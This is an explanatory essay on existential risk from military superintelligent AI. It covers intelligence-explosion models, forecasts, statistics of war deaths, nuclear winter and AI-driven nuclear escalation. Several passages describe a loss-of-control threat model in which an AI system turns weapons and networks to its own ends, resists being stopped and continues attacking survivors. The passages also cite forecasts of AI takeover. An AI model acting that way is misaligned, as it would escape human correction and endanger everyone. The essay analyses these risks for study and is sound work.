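# Existential risk from military use of superintelligent AI, and whether it is a threat of its own kind

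## What is meant by an existential threat, superintelligence and military use

Existential risk from military use of superintelligent AI is the possibility that armed forces with machines far more capable than any human could end humanity or permanently determine its future. Some writers who take this possibility seriously also claim that it differs in kind from the danger posed by past wars. Even the worst of those wars left survivors who could rebuild, and no victor held power forever. These writers argue that military use of superintelligence could leave no one able to rebuild, or let a victor keep power permanently.

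The strength of the argument depends heavily on how its terms are defined. "Existential", "superintelligence" and "military use" each have more than one meaning in this debate, and it is easy to show that something is true under one meaning and then claim it is true under another.

### A state's survival and humanity's

In security affairs, an existential threat is a danger to the survival of a particular state, regime or nation, though humanity as a whole may survive it. Governments apply the phrase to invading armies, insurgencies and a neighbour's nuclear programme, sometimes to justify exceptional measures such as secrecy or a first strike. Securitisation is the term in international relations for the political act of presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies such measures, whether the danger is real or imaginary.

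The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "existential" far more broadly. In a 2002 article, he defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential, a definition he developed further in 2013. For humanity, this means extinction or the loss of most of what it could have become. The part about potential matters a great deal for military AI because it covers lock-in, a state of the world, such as one regime's rule, that nobody can undo. A bad enough lock-in would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition even if nobody died.

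Global catastrophic risks, which fall below this threshold, involve death or damage worldwide but leave recovery possible. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people could be a global catastrophe. It could also be a risk factor, meaning it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself, for example by wrecking the institutions that keep other dangers in check.

A threat can be existential in the security sense, meaning that it could end a state, without being existential for humanity. In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what remained of the Polish–Lithuanian state, which ceased to exist. Humanity survived, as did most Poles, and a Polish state returned in 1918. The reverse is also possible. If one state used superintelligent AI to subdue all the others permanently, its own security planners would have no existential threat left to worry about, but humanity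 might already have suffered an existential catastrophe.

Policy writing often discusses national advantage and human survival together. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a paper by the American research organisation RAND on how the United States should approach superintelligence. RAND recommends a strategy meant to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival with agency". A measure that serves one of these goals can harm the other. For example, a faster national programme may help against a rival but leave less time to make the technology safe.

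### The intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The gap between the two could be large, and the main argument that AI might cross it quickly dates from 1965.

The statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

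The loop begins when people build an AI system that can do AI research. The system designs a more capable successor, or finds a way to run the same abilities on less computing power. The successor is a better researcher, so the next improvement comes sooner or is larger, and the process repeats. Developers can add to this effect by copying AI systems and running the copies in parallel. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more through such copying.

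In 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years, by 2023, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". The computer scientist Marcus Hutter used this prediction as the epigraph to *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Vinge called the turning point the singularity, after which events are said to escape human prediction or control. He reasoned that people can roughly forecast what minds like their own will do, but have no such basis for forecasting what much greater minds will do.

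"Singularity" also has a precise mathematical meaning, and the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it to ask how explosive the loop could really be. Let $A$ be some measure of AI capability. A common model makes the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

If $r$ is 1, capability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If $r$ is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

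The size of $r$ depends on two opposing effects, which Ord takes from economists' models of research. When AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency amounts to doubling the number of researchers. But twice as many researchers do less than twice as much, since they duplicate one another's work; a number $\lambda$, at most 1, captures this. Another number, $\beta$, captures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If the supply of computing power stays fixed, then $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. So the model gives an explosion when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and a slowdown relative to exponential growth when it is smaller. (Strictly, $A$ here measures how cheaply AI can do research and not how clever it is, so what explodes is the supply of labour.)

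Ord adds that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas real improvement comes in rounds, each of which takes some time, which he calls the generation time. A toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why this matters. Suppose AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and by the end of year four infinitely many doublings have taken place. This result requires rounds that shrink towards zero. If a round can never be shorter than a week, say, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and capability stays finite however large each gain is. Ord thinks a minimum length is very likely. Designing better training for a new model takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines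 would take decades.

He instead finds it plausible that progress will go through several phases. It starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage. The growth rate climbs as AI takes over the work, until progress is exponential at a much faster rate, set by machine speed. Progress finally levels off as AI approaches some limit, which might lie well short of perfect intelligence.

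Ord is explicit that none of this makes the loop safe. If AI multiplied the speed of research by ten without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace. In a military rivalry, a state six months behind the leader would then lack what used to be five years of progress. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

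### The case against an explosion

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the strongest case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, partly because he concedes so much. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come near the human level, but he disputes the assumption about growth.

Defenders of the hypothesis usually have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The philosopher David Chalmers compared the gap to that between the most intelligent human and a mouse. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, so most defenders assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad replies that extraordinary claims need extraordinary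 evidence, so someone has to show that such growth is likely and will last, not just that it is possible. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated population growth and predicted an infinite world population in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips are a more relevant example for AI. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry kept up its regular doubling of hardware capacity, known as Moore's law, but its research became eighteen times less productive, so it had to put enormously more labour and money into research to sustain that pace.

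This is good evidence that $\beta$ in Ord's model is well above zero, but it does not show that $\beta$ exceeds $\lambda$, which a refutation would need. The chip industry had to hire its extra researchers from a limited supply of people, whereas in the feedback loop progress itself provides them. The history of drugs and chips contains no example of that. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof holds up better, since it takes a great deal of evidence to show that growth will continue over several orders of magnitude. But it applies to the full singularity hypothesis, and a state might gain a dangerous military lead from an acceleration far too modest to count as a singularity.

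AI researchers have long been split on whether an intelligence explosion is likely. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), people who publish on AI assessed a version of the argument for one: once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, much as in earlier surveys going back to 2016. Across all the survey's questions on the subject, the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought it a substantial possibility.

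### How near superintelligence is in late 2026

Superintelligence does not exist yet, but much of Good's loop, in which AI helps build better AI, now does. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In September, according to GovAI, its competitor OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

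In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation from inside Anthropic. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR judged that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued, though it had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative.

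Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, points out that the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times faster. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She then allows for ideas getting harder to find, the effect Thorstad stresses, and arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" is superintelligence within a year.

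That finding does not establish that extrapolation. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns behave at levels of capability that nobody has reached. One year of doubled progress is evidence against the loop fizzling out at the start, but it provides little evidence about where the loop ends.

Many specialists nonetheless now expect superintelligence sooner than they did before. Experts cited in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published in the military publication Defense One on 19 November, say it may arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published a day earlier, collected other revised forecasts. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expected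 superintelligence by 2030. The commentator Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline and noted that many sceptics remain.

These forecasts change a good deal. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of uncontrolled AI development, lengthened its estimates in January 2026. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote then that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and the revised outlook put superintelligence closer to 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. In November the team was among those who shortened their estimates. Two reversals by one team in a single year are a reason to plan for a range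 of dates and put little weight on any one.

Progress may also be uneven across the skills that matter in war. Ord observes that much recent improvement comes from training on problems where a computer can check the answer, and performance may plateau where no such check exists. A computer can test code and mathematics, but mostly cannot test decisions about deterrence, alliances or the conduct of a real campaign, so an AI could far surpass human programmers while its strategic judgement remained ordinary. Such an AI would not be superintelligent on the strict definition, though it might still be a formidable cyberweapon.

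### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

American government documents have added another source of confusion since September 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in federal usage. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the new term is preferred in official documents and communications. It treats the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology companies signed the same day, as a separate matter. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft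 a new definition.

Trump has explained his preference by saying "It's not artificial, it's super". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts regard the official term as more aspirational than accurate.

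The order changed what officials call the technology without changing the technology itself. In this usage, a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits is Super Intelligence. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* applies the label to the Genesis Mission, a science programme from November 2025, and to a July 2025 measure on permits for data centres, both of which predate the order. The site also announces that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". Under the order, this can mean a race in AI of any kind, so the statement does not establish that the government has declared a race for machines that far exceed the best humans.

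### Three things that "military use" can mean

In the most ordinary sense, military use means that armed forces use AI as a tool, which does not require superintelligence. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff find targets. People set the aims and bear the responsibility, at least formally, and the typical dangers are error, haste and too much trust in the machine.

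A government can also try to build superintelligence for military use, or to get it before a rival does. This may be dangerous years before any such system works. Rivals act on what they expect, so even a programme that will fail can frighten one of them into a reckless decision.

Finally, an AI system could fight for itself, using force or the threat of it to pursue aims that no commander gave it. This is an extreme form of loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own course and people can no longer correct or stop it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned of loss of control in general terms. Giella reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without any constraint, and that he urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. A system that fights for itself need not begin in an army, since one in a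 company's data centre might acquire weapons later.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A targeting tool can make a terrible error, such as mistaking a school for a barracks, without having formed aims of its own. A government's speeches about winning a race show its intentions, but not whether superintelligence can be built or controlled.

### Four routes to catastrophe

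Writers on AI risk sort its dangers in many ways. For military superintelligence, four mechanisms cover most of what they fear:

- Escalation to nuclear war: AI that speeds up decisions, misreads a warning or makes one side fear a disarming attack could turn a crisis into a nuclear exchange that no government wanted.
- Domination by one state: superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so, especially if it could cancel their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.
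- Races and preventive war: governments that fear a rival's superintelligence could neglect safety in order to get there first, or could start a preventive war, an attack that aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.
- Loss of control over the military system itself: an AI to which a state has given weapons, networks and authority could turn them to its own ends, and its commanders could find that they have no means left to stop it.

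## How much war threatens human survival without superintelligence

Whether superintelligence would make war a new kind of danger depends partly on how dangerous war already is. Statisticians have studied this danger using the death tolls of past wars, and climate scientists have modelled how nuclear war would affect the world's food supply. Their work describes possible wars far worse than any in history, but none that would clearly kill everyone.

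### How deadly wars can get

The Correlates of War project, a standard source of data on conflict, lists 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The smallest had about 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, had 16.6 million. These figures exclude civilian deaths.

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars follow a power law, a type of heavy-tailed distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

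For wars above some minimum size $x_{\min}$, a power law makes the chance that a war kills at least $x$ people

$$\Pr(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the chance falls as wars get larger, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes very large wars more likely. In a fit first published in 2018, Clauset estimated $\alpha$ at 1.53 and $x_{\min}$ at 7,061 battle deaths, a threshold that 51 of the 95 wars reached. With this exponent, about 69 per cent of the wars that kill at least a given number of people also kill at least twice that number. This holds whether the number is ten thousand or ten million, so the formula has no size at which wars tend to stop growing.

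### A war with a billion deaths

For a war that kills a billion people or more, the formula gives

$$\Pr(X \ge 10^9) = \left(\frac{10^9}{7061}\right)^{-0.53} \approx 0.0019$$

That is 0.19 per cent of wars above the threshold, or about 0.1 per cent of all 95 wars. In Clauset's data, a new war starts every 1.91 years on average. At that rate, a billion-death war would occur about once in 1,900 years, with about a 5 per cent chance of at least one in any given century.

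This estimate is sensitive to $\alpha$, which has a standard error of 0.07. Moving $\alpha$ by that much in either direction changes the average wait to about 830 or 4,400 years. Clauset's own calculation, which Nautilus reported in a 2018 interview, gave a median wait of 1,339 years, with a 5 per cent chance of less than 400 years and a 5 per cent chance of more than 11,000. He told the magazine that nobody should use such numbers as predictions. He also pointed out that the model cannot hold for the distant past, since human history is long enough that, under the model, a billion-death war should already have happened. One reason it did not is that fewer than a billion people were alive at any time until about 1800.

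Today's population still limits how far the curve can apply. The formula predicts a war that kills at least eight billion people, roughly everyone alive, about once in 5,800 years. It also implies that 30 per cent of such wars would kill at least eighty billion. Because $\alpha$ is below 2, the average death toll under the formula is infinite.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, met the same problem in a much longer record: 565 conflicts since the first century AD, each with more than 3,000 deaths, civilians included. If the average really were infinite, they write, the annihilation of humanity would be just a matter of time. But no war can kill more people than there are, so the true average must be finite. They therefore transform each death toll $Y$ before fitting a curve:

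$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \log\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the smallest toll under study and $H$ is the world population, which Cirillo and Taleb put at 7.2 billion. The transformation stretches tolls close to $H$ towards infinity. They then fit an ordinary unbounded curve to the stretched numbers and convert the result back. A toll of one billion becomes only 1.08 billion, while a toll of seven billion becomes about 26 billion. The transformation therefore barely affects the odds of a billion-death war, but it sharply lowers the odds of a war that kills nearly everyone.

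Their result is still alarming. Scaled to today's population, the conflicts in their data with at least 145,000 deaths killed about 18 million people on average. The average under the corrected curve is about 37 million, because giant wars are so rare that even two thousand years of history contain too few of them to reflect the true average. But the method cannot measure the risk of extinction, because the curve has to end at $H$, which gives the death of every last person a probability of zero.

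The data also do not show whether wars have a maximum size short of killing everyone. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's record killed more than 19 per cent of the world's people, the share they give for China's Three Kingdoms wars. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They suggested that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that governments can manage only so many fronts and allies at once. This is plausible, but their evidence for the largest wars came from only 13 cases. When Clauset and two co-authors tested the shape of the tail in 2009, they found that other curves also fitted the war data and saw no reason to prefer the power law.

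### Whether war is becoming less deadly

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), presented this "long peace" as part of a long decline in violence. If he is right, a single curve fitted to wars from the 19th century to the present overstates the danger.

Clauset tested whether the long peace could be luck. Large wars, which he defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, and about 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. He estimated that the long peace would have to last about another century before anyone could conclude from the numbers alone that the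 risk had changed.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He studied how often wars start separately from how deadly they become, and found no downward trend in deadliness. He argued that small and enormous wars can begin in much the same way and differ in how far they escalate. His fitted curve gives any new war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War. It also gives about a 3 in 10,000 chance of eight billion deaths, which is almost the same as the result from Clauset's formula and open to the same objection about population.

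Part of the disagreement is about units. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel replace Clauset's absolute numbers with battle deaths per 100,000 of world population, which they consider the right measure of a random person's chance of dying in war. Clauset objects that world population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to decline, whether or not war has changed. Statisticians at the University of Oslo used his battle-death figures and still reached conclusions that partly differ from his.

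A war's threat to human survival is better measured by the share of humanity it kills. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent, or some 73 million people in a population of 2.3 billion. But a fall in the average share killed would not show how bad the worst war could be. Nuclear deterrence is one proposed explanation for the long peace since 1945. If this is correct, nuclear weapons have made large wars rarer but increased the number of people the next one could kill. Battle deaths since 1945 do not reflect that increase.

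### From nuclear explosion to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to start fires kilometres away. The blast wave flattens buildings and can start more fires in the rubble. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, covers what happens next. If there is enough to burn and the weather allows it, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

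How long soot stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain soon washes it out. The stratosphere has no rain and mixes little with the air below, so smoke there stays up for years, as *Public health and nuclear winter* explains. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which lifts the smoke higher. The smoke spreads around the globe and blocks the sun.

Climate modellers' standard scenario for a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 teragrams (150 million tonnes) of soot into the stratosphere. Coupe, who worked on one of the main simulations, told Eos that temperatures would fall to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years. The world was about 5°C cooler than now during the last ice age. The soot would also cut sunlight at the surface by around 75 per cent and precipitation by about 58 per cent.

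Crops would fail across much of the Northern Hemisphere. In 2022, a group led by Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, combined climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries. In the scenario with 150 teragrams of soot, the calories from major crops fell by around 90 per cent within three to four years. The explosions would kill about 360 million people, and famine could kill more than 5 billion. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion in the worst case. Both famine figures assume that countries stop trading food. In the smallest scenario, with 100 bombs about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, around 255 million people would be without food by the end of the second year.

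Smoke would also damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths, though far fewer deaths than the famine would cause. Supply chain disruption is a larger worry. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) warned that it would spread through closely connected world markets. Fishing could not make up for the lost harvests, because the cold and dark would also reduce fish stocks.

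### The dispute over soot

All these death tolls depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which scientists have disagreed about since the 1980s. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the argument to a feud between the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Edward Teller. Sagan, who belonged to the group that introduced the idea of nuclear winter, argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker by changing the climate, an outcome later researchers called "self-assured destruction". Teller, a champion of American nuclear superiority, did not deny that cooling was possible but thought the science too uncertain to rely on.

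The modern dispute over nuclear winter began with *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), in which Robock and others simulated a war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs. Those bombs made up less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, yet the simulated cooling was significant and lasted for years. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, modelled the same scenario from the fireballs to the effects on climate. They found limited and short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

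*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) shows that the two teams differ on how much soot the bombs would produce and what kind of fire would follow. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, by a third team, Wagman and colleagues, helps explain how both results are possible. The team modelled individual smoke plumes and fed their soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, they found that fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. The outcome therefore depends on what modern cities contain and how it burns, which nobody has measured well.

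Each side has also questioned the other's independence. Ross notes that the sceptical studies come mostly from laboratories that design nuclear weapons and stand to gain from an aggressive nuclear posture. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, adds that outsiders cannot easily obtain the Los Alamos data and code. But he also reports criticism of Robock's group for overly pessimistic assumptions, and he observes that many later studies reuse the same climate simulations. This reuse weakens the apparent consensus, because papers on crops, fish and ozone that start from the same soot estimate do not independently confirm it.

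The largest estimated death toll, 5 billion, also assumes a very large war. Robock's group assumed that 4,400 weapons would strike urban targets. The National Academies expect a country to hold back about half of its stockpile, and their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. They did no modelling of their own and left out radioactive fallout, so they offer no alternative death toll. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. For now, 5 billion deaths is a credible worst case for a war with 4,400 weapons, but a poor forecast for nuclear war in general.

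### Whether anyone would survive

Even 5 billion deaths would fall short of extinction. The 2022 models covered countries with 6.7 billion people, and roughly a billion of them would survive the worst case, about as many people as lived on Earth in 1800. Australia did better than most countries because its wheat kept growing, and New Zealand also did relatively well. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. To do so, it would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

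Preparation could save many more people. Jehn describes modelling in which countries keep trading and quickly adopt other foods, such as seaweed and protein grown in tanks, which might prevent most famine deaths, perhaps all. He works with an organisation that promotes such foods, and he concedes that nobody has a clear plan for keeping trade alive after a nuclear war. Governments restricted exports during the 2007–2008 rice crisis, when the shortage was far smaller.

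Survival could also be harder than the food models imply. Islands far from the fighting still import fuel and medicines. Australia and New Zealand would probably receive refugees from hungry countries. Most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, so they could miss slower changes in the oceans or the climate. Jehn also cites a study that predicts a mass extinction of species, but notes that there is little modern research on ecosystems after nuclear war.

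None of these problems is a worked-out path to human extinction. Whether survivors could recover is a harder question, and it matters because a permanent collapse would also be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. History is mildly encouraging. Paraguay recovered from the war of 1864–70, in which it may have lost more than half its population. But its neighbours were still functioning, and after a global war there might be no intact economy to trade with. On present evidence, a large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe and a serious risk factor for existential catastrophe.

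### Kahn's doomsday machine

Ordinary nuclear weapons are built to destroy particular targets, and any global famine they caused would be a side effect. By contrast, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that could destroy all human life. It would be buried deep underground, and a computer monitoring sensors across the United States would trigger it automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there.

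Kahn's machine was a thought experiment about deterrence. A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it, and an enemy may doubt that a president would really destroy the world. The machine removes that doubt because a computer would retaliate without waiting for a president's decision. It would therefore deter extremely well, as long as the enemy knew about it and nothing went wrong. Kahn still rejected it because a fault or a misjudged threat would kill everyone, and no one could step in to prevent it.

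There is no evidence that any state has built such a machine. It matters here because it would not need superintelligence. A simple computer following a fixed rule would be enough, provided that someone supplied the weapon and gave up the power to intervene. In principle, a human decision to build a machine that nobody could stop is therefore enough to make a war end in human extinction.

### How war with superintelligence differs

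Estimates of the danger from conventional war rest on a historical record. The record for nuclear war is much thinner, since no two states have ever used nuclear weapons against each other. But scientists can study parts of what would happen, using evidence from the fires in Hiroshima, smoke from large forest fires, and the crop failures after the eruption of Tambora in 1815. Superintelligence has never existed, so there are no past wars involving it from which to estimate the risk, and RAND researchers who studied extinction by AI had to reason from scenarios.

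People at war also usually want to live. Governments often settle when further fighting would do them more harm than good, and Sagan's argument against a first strike depends on the attacker needing food. An AI system that pursued its own aims might not care about a ruined harvest. This difference matters most for loss of control. In a nuclear escalation, a race or a bid for domination, human leaders could still be making the decisions, and fear for their own lives could restrain them.

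Finally, known weapons do damage for a limited time. Arsenals run out, fires burn out, and most of the soot falls from the sky within about a decade. Survivors in New Zealand would endure terrible years, but they would not face further attack. A hostile superintelligence, if one could be built and could keep itself running, might go on acting against people who had escaped the first attack. The usual case for human survival, based on remote islands and stored food, depends on the danger eventually passing.

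## How military AI short of superintelligence raises the risk of nuclear war

Nuclear weapons already exist, and armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence and find targets. Escalation to nuclear war therefore depends less on future inventions than the other routes to catastrophe do. AI could cause such a war without firing any weapons itself, by giving people false information when they have too little time to check it.

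### From an AI output to a launch order

States control their nuclear weapons through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. These include satellites, radars and communication links, as well as the people who interpret warnings, decide whether to strike and carry out the order.

Suppose a state adds AI to its early-warning network. Satellites detect heat that might come from missile engines, and the AI labels it a launch and gives a confidence level. Analysts base an assessment on that label, officers recommend a response, and a leader has a few minutes to decide. If the leader puts bombers on alert, the rival's satellites will detect that too, and its analysts will have to guess whether it is a precaution or the start of an attack. If the rival then raises its own alert, the first state's warning will seem confirmed, even though it may have been false.

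In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) points out that no large dataset of real nuclear attacks exists, so developers would have to train an AI program to warn of nuclear attacks using simulated ones. The program might then misread an event that the simulations left out. An enemy could also hack it or feed it false signals.

Old data is a more ordinary problem. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 US war against Iran, targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. An American missile struck an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. According to Military Times, sources told CNN that preliminary findings traced the coordinates to outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran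 school strike*, reports that people familiar with the campaign blame humans. If they are right, the strike is evidence of bad records rather than AI error, though a program using the same records would have made the same mistake.

A false output does harm only if people believe it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for mistakes, makes that more likely. In 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko warning system reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was at fault and reported a malfunction. Oko used no machine learning, but Horowitz warns that a future officer might trust a more impressive program over their own judgement, or that a government confident in such a program might remove the watch officers altogether.

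Time pressure makes these problems worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later and may have less than ten minutes. Leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas proposed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials raised many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them.

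AI could also help at this stage. Horowitz notes that a program that detected a launch sooner would give the leader more time to think, and that programs do not get tired or angry as human operators do. Whether the gain outweighs the danger depends on how often the program is wrong and whether anyone uses the extra time to check its warning.

### Six ways AI could raise nuclear risk

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely, of which only the first gives AI any part in the launch decision.

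1. A state could let AI authorise a launch, or let it draw up target lists that nobody reviews once leaders have ordered a strike.
2. AI could speed up a conflict until leaders have too little time to think. The AI need not even exist, since a state that merely believes its rival has such systems may rush its own decisions.
3. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids, the computers that give access to intelligence, or the vehicles and aircraft that carry warheads.
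4. Forgeries and disinformation made with AI could leave leaders and the public unable to agree on what has happened, which would make a crisis harder to calm.
5. An attacker could use AI to break into NC3. A cyberattack on conventional forces could also look like an attack on NC3 if both rely on the same systems.
6. AI elsewhere in the armed forces could upset the nuclear balance. If naval drones became good at tracking missile submarines, the submarines' owner might fear a disarming attack, even if the drones were only there to watch.

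Some of these could lead to a war that somebody chose, for example because a state thought it could destroy its rival's submarines. Others would lead to war by mistake. Maas and colleagues use the term inadvertent escalation for cases in which a state acts on wrong information. In accidental escalation, human and machine failures combine to produce a launch that nobody properly decided on. In catalytic escalation, a third party tricks or provokes two nuclear states into fighting each other. Requiring a human to order every launch is a reasonable defence against accidental escalation, but it does much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the human would rely on the same wrong information and give the order in good faith.

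The nearest precedent for handing the launch decision to a machine is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the late Cold War. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff in Moscow did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. It resembled Kahn's doomsday machine but kept a few people in the chain of command. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in automating the decision further.

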